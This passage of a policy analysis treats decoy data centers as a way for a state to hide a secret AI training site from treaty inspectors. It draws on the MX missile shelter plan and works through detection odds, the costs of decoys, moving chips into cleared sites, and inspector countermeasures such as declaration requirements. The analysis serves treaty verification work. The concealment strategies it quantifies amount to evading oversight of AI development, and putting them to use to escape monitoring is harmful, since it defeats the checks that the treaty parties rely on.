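In 1979 the Carter administration decided to hide 200 MX nuclear missiles among thousands of decoys in 4,600 concrete shelters in Nevada and Utah. Each missile would have 23 shelters, 22 of them holding decoys, and a large truck would shuffle the missile and decoys among them. The Soviet Union would have to attack every shelter to be sure of destroying every missile. *MX Missile Basing* (1981), a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, estimated the system's cost at $37.2 billion in 1980 dollars, or about $8 million per shelter, including the missiles.

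The arithmetic resembles the detection formula, with warheads in place of visits. If each Soviet warhead had an 85 percent chance of destroying its target, 3,000 warheads would destroy 2,550 shelters and leave about 89 missiles. OTA calculated that the United States would need 8,250 shelters to save 100 missiles from 7,000 warheads, and 12,500 shelters to save the same number from 12,000 warheads. A violator would likewise have to add decoys as the number of visits grew.

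A violator would have an advantage that the Air Force lacked. The Air Force had to choose the number of shelters years before it could know how many warheads the Soviet Union would build. An AI treaty would set the number of visits, so a violator would know it when deciding how many decoys to build, and the inspecting side might need years of negotiation to raise it.

The harder part of the plan was making the decoys match. OTA lists ten kinds of physical evidence that might reveal a missile, including heat, sound, gravity, magnetism, chemical traces and the tilt of the ground under its weight. A shelter with a missile would use 10 to 20 kilowatts of electricity, so the empty ones might need dummy loads, much like heaters in a decoy data center. Crews would have to do the same work, for the same length of time, at every shelter. Other proposals were to mask the evidence with noise or vary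 it randomly from one decoy to the next.

OTA warned that a single overlooked sign could reveal the position of every missile, and that the United States might never learn that the Soviet Union had found it. Decoy data centers carry the same risk, which the screening calculation left out by assuming that each decoy passes or fails separately. Decoys of the same design would tend to fail together. Suppose inspectors have an 80 percent chance of finding a sign that exposes all 120 decoys and a 20 percent chance of finding nothing. Their chance of finding the real site is then about 81 percent, compared with 21 percent if each decoy independently had an 80 percent chance of being exposed.

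A violator could reduce this risk by making its decoys different from one another, though it would lose the savings from repeating one design. Decoys made from existing buildings would already differ. A violator's decoys can also match the real site less closely than the Air Force's could, because outsiders have no confirmed example of the secret data center to compare them with. That advantage shrinks after the first visit, because inspectors can then look for the same outward signs at the remaining sites.

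Other parts of the MX plan don't carry over. An inspector can look inside a data center and cross it off the list, which a Soviet commander couldn't do with a shelter before deciding whether to attack it. The Air Force could also truck a missile to another shelter, whereas a data center stays where it is. And the American plan hid the missiles' locations but not their number. It included features that would let the Soviet Union verify the number, such as view ports in the shelters, although GAO's *The MX Weapon System* judged the ports unnecessary. *A Comparison of the Characteristics of Three Sampling Schemes* (Berinati and Henry, 1980) examined how to choose samples for such inspections. The owner of a decoy data center would admit to nothing and provide no features to help inspectors verify it.

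The United States never built the shelters, so their decoys never faced a determined adversary. OTA found no physical reason the concealment had to fail, but it thought only tests with full-scale equipment could give confidence in it. A state with decoy data centers would have even less opportunity to test them, since it wouldn't know exactly which sensors the other side had.

### Scrutiny of the whole country

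Decoys may lead other governments to watch the country more closely, which a state with a real secret site should want to avoid. If the treaty's members discovered a hall full of heaters and responded by allowing ten visits instead of five, the chance of finding the real site among 24 decoys would double to 40 percent. The violator would need 25 more decoys to bring it back to 20 percent, and would have to build them under closer observation.

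Honest but ambiguous sites, such as idle commercial data centers, avoid this problem and cost the deceiver nothing. Adding H such sites to the formula gives:

chance of finding the real site = K ÷ (N + H + 1)

With 24 honest sites and no decoys, five visits have the same 20 percent chance as before. If 50 Chinese computing centers looked suspicious for innocent reasons, as in the earlier example, the chance would be about 10 percent.

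The inspecting side can reduce H more easily than N, because most honest owners have no reason to stay under suspicion. A treaty could require states to declare every data center above 10 MW, whatever it contained, and let owners invite inspections that don't count toward the limit on visits. With perhaps 335 to 1,325 such data centers worldwide, the list would be manageable. It would also have to include large cryptocurrency mines. An undeclared building with a data center's cooling plant would then break the rules even if it were empty, and its owner could no longer claim to have been falsely accused.

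### Using a decoy again

After inspectors have found a decoy empty and left, the owner could still move real chips into it. An operating decoy already has most of the equipment the chips would need.

If the violator could secretly move the chips every year, inspectors could not permanently rule out any site. With 24 decoys and five visits a year, their chance of finding the chips within five years would fall from 100 percent to 67 percent, and the average search would take roughly five years instead of 2.6.

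Moving the chips would be risky. The reference site holds about 9,600 servers, and a satellite might photograph the trucks. Lost computing time would cost about $2.3 million a day. Cameras and seals at the inspected building would make the move even harder. Refitting is a reason to watch sites after a visit, but it doesn't restore the full value of a decoy.

### Competition with the real project

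Decoys also use resources that the real project might need. Twenty-four decoys, each running at the middle load of 81 MW, would draw about 1,940 MW and cost $1.4 billion a year in electricity. Each would need a connection of 120 to 140 MW, along with cooling units and generators that already have long waiting lists. The $28.8 billion for 24 complete buildings would pay for seven and a half real sites.

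The violator could instead spend the money on hiding the real site better. If concealment halved the chance that the site was on the inspectors' list, it would protect the site as much as adding 25 decoys to a list of 25 sites. But some ways of hiding a site are expensive and slow. Teague and colleagues conclude that only a well-resourced state willing to accept large costs and delays could carry out a major training run underwater, mostly because the network equipment needs constant hands-on repair. They consider underground or industrially disguised sites more likely.

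Competition for resources is a strong objection to building new decoys but a weak one to using idle buildings, which already have their equipment. A state that is short mainly of chips may also have buildings and power to spare. But the supply of idle buildings is limited. If 2 percent of China's 24 GW of data center capacity stood empty, the empty space could hold nearly five reference sites. With five decoys and one real site, inspectors would have an 83 percent chance of finding the real one in five visits.

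To reach 24 decoys, the violator would have to build 19 new ones in addition to using five idle halls. At the Chinese price of $296 million for each visual decoy, and $5 million for each idle hall, the total would be about $5.6 billion, or one and a half times the cost of the real site. The violator could get all 24 at the lowest price only if about 10 percent of the country's capacity were empty, in blocks of the right size.
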